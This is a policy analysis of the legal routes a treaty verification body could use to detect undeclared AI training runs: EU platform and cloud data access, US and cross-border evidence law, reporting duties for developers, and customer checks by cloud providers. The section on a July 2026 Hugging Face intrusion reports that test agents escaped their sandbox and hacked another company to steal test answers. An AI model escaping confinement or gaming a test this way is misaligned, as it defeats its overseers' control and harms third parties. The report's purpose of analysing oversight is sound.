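Suppose the team gets this far and finds 300 accounts that seem to run on an unknown AI model. The team could publish a paper describing the network's size, its behaviour and perhaps the model's characteristic errors, and the verification body could read it like anyone else.

The team could not simply add a list of account holders. Platforms give access under Article 40(4) for the "sole purpose" of research on systemic risks and the measures against them, and researchers must respect users' rights when they publish. The Commission notes in its rules that findings can be valuable for enforcing the DSA, but it doesn't extend this to other laws or treaties. If the team passed names to a verification body, it would be using the data for a different purpose, and the coordinator could end its access.

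Goanta and Iamnitchi ask whether Article 40 suits forensic work that resembles contract research. At present it probably doesn't. If a verification body paid for a research project and secretly used it as an investigation, and this came out, platforms would have a strong argument for resisting every later application.

If undeclared AI development were an offence, a prosecutor could still use the published paper to justify a targeted query to the platform for the account holders' details.

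### Personal data in research

Data about identifiable users remain personal data even when the users posted them publicly, so both the platform and the researcher need a legal basis under the GDPR. The platform's basis is its legal obligation to comply with a reasoned request. Researchers can't rely on that obligation, so they normally use either a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on users. Posts can reveal a person's politics, health or religion, and researchers who process such data also need one of the GDPR's special grounds, such as scientific research.

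The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, provided that researchers use safeguards such as replacing names with codes. A study of fake accounts can therefore use login records that the platform kept for security. A verification body investigating a developer could not rely on this rule and would face the ordinary purpose limitation.

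An AI verification body would also struggle to find a legal basis under the GDPR for processing personal data. A public-interest task must be set out in EU or member state law, and public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks. The GDPR's rules on transfers outside the EU would apply as well.

Applicants for personal data must show that they have considered the risks to users, usually with a formal impact assessment. Coordinators may consult the data protection authorities, which can still investigate the project later. The authorities' joint board, the EDPB, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* in September 2026. The guidelines cover subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and the protection of children, but their table of contents lists no section on Article 40. Researchers must therefore work from the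 GDPR itself, the Commission's rules and the coordinators' own guidance.

### If the Commission asked instead

The Commission could get the same records under Article 40(1) without meeting any of the conditions for researchers. It sets its own reasonable deadline and doesn't have to publish an overview of the request. It can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA.

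The Commission would have a plausible reason to ask about the 300 accounts. The DSA requires very large platforms to consider how fake or automated accounts add to systemic risks. To check whether the platform had done this properly, Commission staff could ask for records of suspicious networks, including devices and login addresses.

Regulators could not then pass those records to a verification body, because Article 40(2) allows them to use the data only to check compliance with the DSA. The Commission could tell the platform that its controls were too weak, and the platform might remove the accounts. Removing them would protect European users but also warn the developer.

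EU legislators could amend Article 40(2) to let the Commission report suspected undeclared programmes to a verification body. This would be simpler than stretching the definition of a researcher, and the Commission already has staff who know the platforms' systems. Other parties to the agreement might object that the Commission acts for only one of them. Most of the designated platforms are American, and US officials have attacked the DSA as a burden on US companies. They would probably object even more if the law were used to investigate US AI developers.

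### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. According to PPC Land, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT answers prompts partly by searching the web and is therefore a hybrid service that counts as a search engine. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that the DSA has no separate category for very large AI services.

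OpenAI has four months from notification to meet the stricter duties, which include giving vetted researchers access to data. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027", while PPC Land gives it as the end of December 2026. Either way, the duties had not yet begun in early December. Coimisiún na Meán will be the coordinator because OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin.

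ChatGPT's account records could contain traces of an undeclared programme. A developer might open many accounts and train its own model on ChatGPT's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI could see the volume of questions and perhaps that the accounts were linked. But a researcher would find it hard to present distillation as a systemic risk to Europeans, since the most obvious victim is OpenAI.

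The designation also lets the Commission ask OpenAI, under Article 40(3), to explain the design and testing of ChatGPT's algorithms, though again only to check compliance with the DSA. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. A hidden model without a public service of its own would never reach 45 million users, so the Commission couldn't designate it. Duties on developers themselves come from a different law, the EU AI Act.

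### Plans in the United Kingdom

The DSA doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to introduce similar rules. They can make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. The Act doesn't itself give researchers any data.

Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, writes that access to social media data has become harder to get. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool a year later. Boutopoulou, who works for a publicly funded taskforce on the subject, argues that without better access nobody outside the companies can tell whether new protections for children work. British regulations on data access could also help researchers find AI-run accounts that deceive or harm users.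 But an undeclared training run is not in itself an online safety issue, so ministers would probably need a new power from Parliament to cover it.

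## Cross-border orders for cloud and network records

Neither the DSA nor the planned British rules would cover the shell company's cloud account. Investigators would need records from its American cloud provider, and perhaps from the companies that carry its internet traffic. Police and prosecutors routinely obtain such records, including from abroad, but almost always need a criminal investigation to do so.

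### What the operators keep

A cloud provider's subscriber details include the customer's name, address and means of payment. Its billing system shows which machines the customer rented and for how many hours, and its connection logs show when someone logged in and from which IP address. The customer's files, including training data and the finished model, are content.

Network operators know less about the customer than cloud providers do, but more about the traffic. Many of their routers produce flow records, which summarise a connection by its two addresses, its start and end times and the number of bytes sent. Encryption hides the content but not these details. Busy routers often examine only a sample of packets, the small units in which data travel. If a router samples one packet in 1,000, a login of 200 packets has about an 18% chance of leaving any trace. Copying a one-terabyte model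 takes about 670 million packets, so it would certainly show up. Flow records are therefore better for finding large transfers between data centres than for finding the person who arranged them.

American law does not generally require companies to keep such logs for a set period. But an American authority can require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while the authority seeks permission to see them.

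### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets a different legal standard for each kind of record. It covers companies that carry messages and companies that sell storage or computing to the public, so it applies to the shell company's provider.

| Kind of record | In the shell company's account | What an American authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber details | Name, address, payment method, type and length of service, login times, assigned IP addresses | A subpoena, which some agencies can issue themselves |
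| Other non-content data | Addresses the rented machines exchanged data with, and how much | A court order, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation |
| Content | Training data, code, messages, the model | A warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause |

The US Stored Communications Act, as published on the US government's GovInfo site, expressly requires a warrant for messages stored for 180 days or less. It lets investigators obtain some older content without a warrant, but since an appeals court ruled against that practice in 2010, they have generally sought warrants for all content.

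Only the subpoena can be used outside a criminal investigation. A regulator with subpoena powers under another statute, as the Bureau of Industry and Security has for export controls, can use them to identify a cloud customer in a civil case. Congress could give the same power to officials enforcing a declaration rule for AI developers.

The Act also restricts what providers may volunteer. They normally can't give customer records to an American agency without legal process, but they may give non-content data "to any person other than a governmental entity", according to a copy of the law hosted by Fresno State. That clause is still in force, and "governmental entity" means a federal, state or local body in the United States. Under this Act, the cloud provider could therefore give a verification body the shell company's name, bank account and login addresses without a court order. It would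 have little reason to, because its contracts promise customers confidentiality, European privacy law may apply to the people involved, and it would lose business if it became known for giving away records. But legislators who wanted to require such disclosures would not have to repeal a federal ban first.

### Five ways to get records from abroad

An investigator outside the United States can't use an American subpoena. The table lists the main alternatives, from the slowest to the fastest.

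| Route | Who may ask | For what offences | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | A prosecutor, through two governments | Often only conduct that is a crime in both countries | Many months |
| UN cybercrime convention | The same | The convention's own offences, and others punishable by at least four years in prison | No fixed deadline |
| Budapest Convention and its Second Protocol | Criminal justice authorities of the parties | Any crime, if the evidence is electronic | No fixed deadline under the convention; 30 to 90 days under the protocol |
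| CLOUD Act agreements | Authorities of countries that have an agreement with the United States | Serious crime | Set by each order |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Judges and, for basic records, prosecutors in EU countries | Any crime for subscriber details; mostly those punishable by at least three years for traffic data and content | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |

Under mutual legal assistance, a Belgian prosecutor would send a request to the justice ministry in Brussels, which would forward it to the US Justice Department. An American prosecutor would then ask a judge for an order that met US legal standards, and the records would come back by the same path. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. At that rate, the Belgian prosecutor would learn who had rented the chips about nine months after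 the rental ended.

The UN convention would mostly use the same kind of request, with 24-hour contact points to speed up urgent ones. It is interesting for AI verification because its signatories include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with the EU and many of its members (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The United States has not signed. Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 the convention had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia, which proposed the convention, plans to put it to its parliament by the end of the year and ratify it with reservations.

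The convention covers offences such as hacking and fraud, not AI development. Governments will meet in January to consider negotiating a protocol, which could add offences. Propp fears that Russia will use the meeting to promote state control of information, which gives Western governments a reason to keep any new list of crimes short. Even if an AI offence were added, the convention would let a government refuse a request that it thought would harm its security, and a government with a secret AI programme would presumably see requests for evidence about it as harmful.

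### The Budapest Convention and its Second Protocol

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention has been in force since 2004 and is open to countries outside Europe. Papua New Guinea became its 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime*. The United States, Japan and nearly all EU countries are parties, but China and Russia are not. Parties must outlaw certain computer crimes, such as hacking, but the convention's rules on gathering evidence apply to any crime that leaves electronic traces. A prosecutor can ask another party to have data preserved for at least 60 days, which leaves time for the slower request for the data itself.

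The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) would shorten that slower step. It would let the Belgian prosecutor send an order for subscriber details straight to a provider in another country. If the provider refused, or hadn't answered after 30 days, the prosecutor would have to go through the provider's government. That government should try to serve the order within 45 days, and must then give the provider no more than 20 days to produce subscriber details or 45 to produce traffic data. This government route could therefore take 65 days for subscriber details and 90 for traffic data. The protocol doesn't cover content, except in emergencies that threaten someone's life or safety and in joint investigations.

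Governments can weaken the direct route when they join, by opting out of it or requiring notice of each order. Hungary and Costa Rica, which both ratified in 2026, chose to require notice, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. By August, 52 countries had signed and four had ratified, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. If the fifth came in December 2026, the protocol would take effect on 1 April 2027, at first only among those five countries. The United States signed on the opening day but has not ratified.

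### CLOUD Act agreements

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that a warrant couldn't apply abroad. Congress ended the dispute with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it. The shell company's provider therefore could not refuse an American warrant on the grounds that the files were in Frankfurt.

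The Act also lets the US government sign agreements under which foreign authorities send orders for content and other records directly to American companies. In findings reprinted in GovInfo's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018), Congress described these agreements as a solution for governments that share a commitment to the rule of law, privacy and civil liberties. By the end of 2025, two agreements were in force, one with the United Kingdom since 2022 and one with Australia since 2024. Talks with the EU and Canada had not yet led to an agreement.

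According to the US Justice Department, British authorities made more than 20,000 requests in the first two years of the British agreement, most of them for wiretaps, while American authorities made 63. The imbalance is understandable because most of the large providers are American.

An order must concern a serious crime, which the British agreement defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least three years. It must name a specific person, account, address or device, and a judge or another independent authority must be able to review it. It can't target Americans or anyone in the United States. A foreign government also can't issue an order on behalf of a third government or to collect information for one. That rule would stop Britain from ordering records for Scher and colleagues' technical body, which shares what it receives with other governments.

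### The EU's e-Evidence rules

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation is the newest and fastest of these routes. It began to apply on 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark (McCann FitzGerald, *E-Evidence Regulation*). It lets a court or prosecutor in one country order a provider in another to produce data, or to preserve them for 60 days with a possible 30-day extension. Providers must start preserving data immediately (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

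American companies are covered if they offer services in the EU, because they must name an establishment or representative there to receive the orders. The orders apply wherever the companies store the data. According to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026), a company that fails to comply risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A prosecutor can order subscriber details, or an IP address needed only to identify a user, for any crime. Orders for other traffic data or content normally require a judge and a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. For these orders, the issuing authority must usually notify the country where the provider has its EU base, and that country can object within ten days. One ground for objecting is that the conduct isn't a crime there.

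The system is still incomplete. Conventus Law warned shortly before the system started that many of the national laws and designated authorities it depends on were not yet in place. A Belgian court may therefore be able to issue an order in principle that the Irish office isn't yet ready to enforce.

### An order for the cloud account

Suppose Belgium makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of three years, to take part in an undeclared training run. A whistleblower in Brussels names the shell company on the first day of its 23-day rental, and a Belgian prosecutor opens an investigation. The prosecutor sends the cloud provider's representative in Dublin a preservation order and a production order for subscriber details. By day ten, with the training run less than half finished, the prosecutor has the director's name, the bank account that pays the bills, the type of machines and the address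 used to open the account.

A list of everyone who logged in afterwards, or of the addresses the machines exchanged data with, would probably count as traffic data, so a judge would have to approve the order. Ireland could block the order if it had no equivalent offence. The model itself would be even harder to obtain, because the Stored Communications Act generally forbids American companies to give content to a foreign government that has no CLOUD Act agreement. The provider could raise this conflict, and a Belgian court would then have to weigh it.

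If Belgium had no such offence, the prosecutor would have no crime to investigate and couldn't send any order, even if the country had signed the AI agreement. A breach of the EU's AI Act wouldn't be enough, because the Act itself provides for administrative fines rather than criminal penalties. The prosecutor might find an ordinary crime, such as forging identity papers, but would then be entitled only to records relevant to that crime.

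An AI agreement could close this gap by obliging its parties to create the offence, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons. The drafters would need to choose the penalty carefully, because a maximum sentence of four years would satisfy the e-Evidence Regulation, the British CLOUD Act agreement and the UN convention, while a maximum of two would allow little more than a request for subscriber details. The parties would also need to define the offence in similar ways. If one country outlawed undeclared runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and another only those above 10²⁵, the second could say that a run between those limits was lawful on its territory.

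The records would belong to the Belgian case file, and the verification body would have no right to see them. The EU's rules on police data generally allow transfers to an international organisation only if it has a role in preventing or prosecuting crime, and a body that checks declarations might not have one. The Second Protocol requires permission from the country that supplied the records before anyone passes them to an international organisation. In Hungary and Costa Rica, that permission would have to come from the prosecution service.

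Prosecutors may also keep a file closed for years to protect a trial, while the verification body wants to know within a month whether a government is cheating. A short statement from the prosecutor that a named company had rented a given number of chips would often be enough, and would contain little personal data. The agreement could require prosecutors to provide such a statement unless doing so would damage a case.

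All of this assumes that the records are in a country willing to enforce the order. The developer's home country may be unwilling, and some states forbid companies from giving data to foreign investigators without official permission.

### Location data and the Fourth Amendment

Investigators need a name to get an order for the shell company's account. Without one, they might ask a provider to search all its customers' records for a pattern. The US Supreme Court recently examined a search of this type.

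In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI had conducted a Fourth Amendment search when it obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations from his mobile operators. The Court held that the government generally needs a warrant for this. The agents had used a court order with a lower legal standard, shown in the middle row of the table on the Stored Communications Act. The ruling also limited the Court's earlier *Miller* decision on bank records.

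*Chatrie v. United States* extended that protection on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time. Google searched its users' location histories and found 19 accounts within 150 metres of the bank in the hour around the robbery. The question, as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains, was whether even a few hours of such data are protected, and the Court decided by six votes to three that they are, although Okello Chatrie had opted in to Google's service. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't hand over private information for the government's use "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

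The decision does not change the legal protection of most cloud records. A list of companies that rented more than 100,000 chip-hours last month does not reveal anyone's movements, and lower courts have generally treated subscriber details and IP addresses like the bank records in *Miller*. A developer outside the United States has an even weaker claim to protection, because in 1990 the Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad. But flow records from an ordinary internet provider can show when a family is at home and which sites it visits, so American customers could now argue more persuasively that the government needs a warrant for those records.

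It isn't clear that a judge could grant such a warrant. A warrant must rest on probable cause and describe what investigators will search, which is difficult when they want everyone's records to find a suspect. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the majority left it to lower courts to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* met those requirements.

### Data retention in the EU

European courts have also ruled on whether companies can be required to keep these records in the first place. An EU directive of 2006 made telephone and internet companies store traffic data on all their customers for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in 2014. Two years later, in a case about Swedish and British laws, the court ruled that governments can't impose general retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime.

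The Court has since allowed some exceptions. Its 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net* allowed a government facing a serious threat to national security to order general retention for a limited period, if a court or independent body could review the order. It also permitted targeted retention, based on particular people or places, and general retention of subscribers' identities and the IP addresses assigned to them. In 2024 the Court let French authorities use stored IP addresses to identify people suspected of online copyright infringement, provided companies kept the addresses strictly separate from other data.

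These judgments would make it fairly easy to connect the shell company's login address to a European subscriber, but they would help much less with searching flow records for signs of distributed training. A law that made every network operator store those records to detect a crime would almost certainly fail. A government might defend the law on national security grounds, but it would have to show a real threat that was present or foreseeable, and the existence of an AI agreement wouldn't prove one. In 2022 the Court added that police can't use data kept for national security to investigate ordinary crimes, however serious, so the Belgian prosecutor couldn't use the records that revealed the programme.

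The operators could not send everything to the verification body either. In another 2020 judgment, the Court rejected a British law that let ministers order companies to pass everybody's traffic data to the intelligence agencies.

Targeted retention is more promising. The Court has mentioned places such as airports and stations as possible targets. It has not considered a law limited to the connections of large data centres, but one might qualify on similar reasoning. Most of that traffic passes between machines, so storing its volumes and endpoints would expose far fewer people than storing the traffic of whole cities.

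### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States, even when they were not investigating a crime. American companies that carried or stored the communications could be compelled to help. A special court approved the general procedures once a year, and the agencies then chose targets without individual court orders. They had about 292,000 targets in 2024.

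"Foreign intelligence" includes information about national security and foreign affairs, which is broad enough to cover another government's breach of an AI agreement. Agencies could have targeted the developer's email and cloud accounts on that basis, but not every customer of the provider, because each target had to be a particular person or organisation. In most cases they could not have targeted a shell company incorporated in Delaware, because the Act treats such companies as American. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to assist to more firms with access to communications equipment, partly to cover data centres.

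Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House of Representatives failed to extend it. Collection continues because the law lets existing authorisations run until they expire, and the surveillance court renewed them in March. They last until March 2027, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they don't, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

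In November the intelligence chiefs and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a push by two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, to do so before the new Congress takes over. Supporters want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Privacy groups oppose this and want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for information about Americans. The question was still open on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). One competing bill would also narrow the range of companies that have to help.

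If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target whose communications they collect inside the United States. They will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A developer working for its government would qualify, but a private company hiding its work from its own government might not, even though an AI agreement would forbid the work of both.

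### Sharing intelligence with an international body

American agencies may give foreign intelligence to other governments and international organisations, but they don't have to. If the information was collected under section 702, court-approved rules limit what they can pass on about Americans. Officials must also decide whether disclosing the information would reveal how they obtained it.

A separate statute bars the United States from giving intelligence to the United Nations or an affiliated organisation unless the President certifies to Congress that procedures are in place to protect sources and methods, or waives this requirement in the interest of national security. A verification body outside the UN system would avoid this rule, but US intelligence agencies would probably ask it for similar protection.

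Scher and colleagues' technical body could hardly guarantee secrecy. Officials in Beijing would see any report on a Chinese programme, and those running the programme could then change their accounts and perhaps work out which provider had supplied the data. American agencies would be more likely to share a location or a company name, without the messages that revealed it, and leave inspectors to find their own evidence.

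## Reporting duties for AI developers and cloud providers

Prosecutors and intelligence agencies usually have to choose a target before they can ask for its records. Mandatory reports, like those American banks file, remove that step. Legislators have now given AI developers some reporting duties, and researchers have proposed others for the cloud companies that rent out AI chips.

### Four laws on developers

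California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. The Illinois rules on published safety plans and outside audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

The three state laws cover "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They share a definition of the "critical safety incident" that triggers a report. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people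 or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No provision for it |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models have a link to New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe one has happened | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Possible, because the office may share with "other governmental entities" |
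| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, as in New York | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | No provision for it |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | With foreign regulators, under confidentiality agreements |

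If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority.

An incident report under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries would interest a verification body more than the incident reports, because developers must send them even when nothing has gone wrong and they can concern unreleased models.

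California's officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same limit. A federal agency could perhaps forward an incident report to a verification body, since neither law restricts what federal officials do with it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, lets the new office share both kinds of document with "governmental entities". It doesn't define that term, so New York's lawyers would have to decide whether it includes an organisation created by treaty.

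### What the European Commission can demand

Of the four laws, only the AI Act requires a developer to notify an authority when a model reaches a certain size. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. This is close to the declaration that an AI agreement would require, but the duty applies only to companies that place models on the EU market. A developer that used its model only internally could argue that it was not covered.

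The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a form based on the code. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* casts doubt on whether this will hold in practice.

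Under Article 91, the Commission can also demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, with outside experts if it wishes. The provider may have to give access through an ordinary software interface or by other means, including the source code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

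None of the state reporting systems gives its recipient access to a model comparable to the Commission's. But the Commission has to know which provider to ask, and Article 91 doesn't let it collect customer lists from cloud companies. Article 78(5) allows the Commission to share what it learns with another country's regulators under a confidentiality agreement, but doesn't mention international organisations, so a verification body would need an amendment or a separate agreement with the EU.

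### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how narrow the reporting triggers are. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an article from the research group Institute for Law and AI, reconstructs the incident from the two companies' statements.

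OpenAI had been testing how well agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no internet connection. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nobody appears to have told them to do this.

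The intrusion killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category in the state laws could apply. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three conditions. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer, which is arguable because the agents may have tried whatever worked without hiding it. Second, the deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, which is probably the case because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, not escape. Third, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which they consider the hardest condition to meet. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

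The table gives the deadlines that would have applied if the incident had qualified and OpenAI had learned of its agents' role only on the day of its announcement. If OpenAI knew earlier, each deadline would have been earlier.

| Law | Position in July 2026 | Who would have been told | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force, but arguably not triggered | Office of Emergency Services | 5 August |
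| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force; same definition | Department of Financial Services | 24 July |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed on 6 July, not yet in force; same definition | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 24 July |
| EU AI Act | Duty in force, Commission's fines not yet available | AI Office | 26 July under the code of practice |

The European date assumes that the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the code allows five days to report. OpenAI has signed the code, but it could still have argued that the Act didn't cover an unreleased model in an internal test, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

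No law would have required anyone to tell an international body. The public learned of the intrusion before any of these deadlines because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it and published a statement. A verification body might learn of a hidden programme in the same way, if the programme damaged somebody who keeps good logs. But the developer behind this intrusion was identified only because OpenAI came forward. A developer hiding a programme would stay silent, and investigators would have to trace the attack through rented servers and payment records.

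Arnold and Llerena want legislators to lower the threshold for a basic report, cover internal models explicitly and let agencies ask follow-up questions. In an emergency, a company could send a short notice first and the details later. New York is best placed to try this because its new office can write regulations. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), those regulations could require more information after an incident.

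### Customer checks for rented computing

Cloud providers can report on AI developers that would never report on themselves. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify their largest AI customers, as banks identify account holders. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their most advanced chips.

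The scheme would apply above a threshold of total computing operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could estimate a customer's operations from its bill without looking at its code or data. When a customer approached the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity of every beneficial owner (anyone who ultimately owns or controls the company). It would check these against government registers, ask what the computing was for, and find out whether the customer was subletting it.

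Providers would then report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the Commerce Department. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs such as money from an unclear source, logins from a country of concern, large data transfers to or from such a country, and requests for far more computing than leading models normally need. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud provider could cut the customer off at any time.

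The shell company in the earlier example would match several of these signs but fall below the proposed threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, while the shell company's bill is about $1.1 million. A scheme built for Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would need a threshold of 10²⁴ operations or lower.

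It would also have to deal with customers who split their orders. The example's 1,000 chips run for 23 days, or 552,000 chip-hours. Twelve shell companies could rent 46,000 chip-hours each, for about $92,000 apiece. Detecting this would require providers to report much smaller customers, and someone to recognise that the 12 companies shared an owner or a bank account. Egan and Heim propose that providers exchange information about suspected splitting, and ask the government for guidance on how to do so without breaking American competition law.

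Experience with banks suggests that a reporting duty would not be enough without enforcement. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and filings rose sharply.

### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records of who uses how much computing, verifying what customers tell regulators, and restricting customers who break the rules. Record-keeping and verification matter most for finding an undeclared programme.

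Providers can probably tell training from inference, the everyday use of a finished model, from the number and type of chips, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. They can also estimate how many operations a job has used. They can't see what data a customer trains on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's files. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to keep data hidden even from the provider, could eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else. They also warn that a customer might disguise a training run so that it is misclassified.

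The simplest way to use these records for verification would be to compare two lists. Developers would declare their large training runs, and providers would report every customer whose usage looked like one. If a reported run had no matching declaration, inspectors would have a name and a data centre to start with. Unlike a bank filing a suspicious-activity report, the provider wouldn't have to judge whether the customer had done anything wrong.

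The comparison would have to include companies that own their chips. Many leading developers run their own data centres or work closely with a company that does, and Heim and colleagues argue that a firm shouldn't escape the rules by treating its computing as internal. But a developer that runs its own data centres also keeps the records, so outsiders would need another source to check them against.

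### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The US government nearly adopted part of this scheme. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The department published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024.

Under the proposal, American cloud providers would have had to identify and verify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, keep records, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking, including the customer's identity, how it paid, and details of the training run. The department left the technical definition of such a model for later. Biden's order used 10²⁶ operations as its starting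 point, a hundred times more than the shell company needs.

Even so, the identity checks would have applied to the shell company, because they covered foreign customers of any size. Its cloud provider would have recorded the beneficial owner's name before the company used any chips. A reasonably careful developer would have named a stand-in, but there would still have been someone to question.

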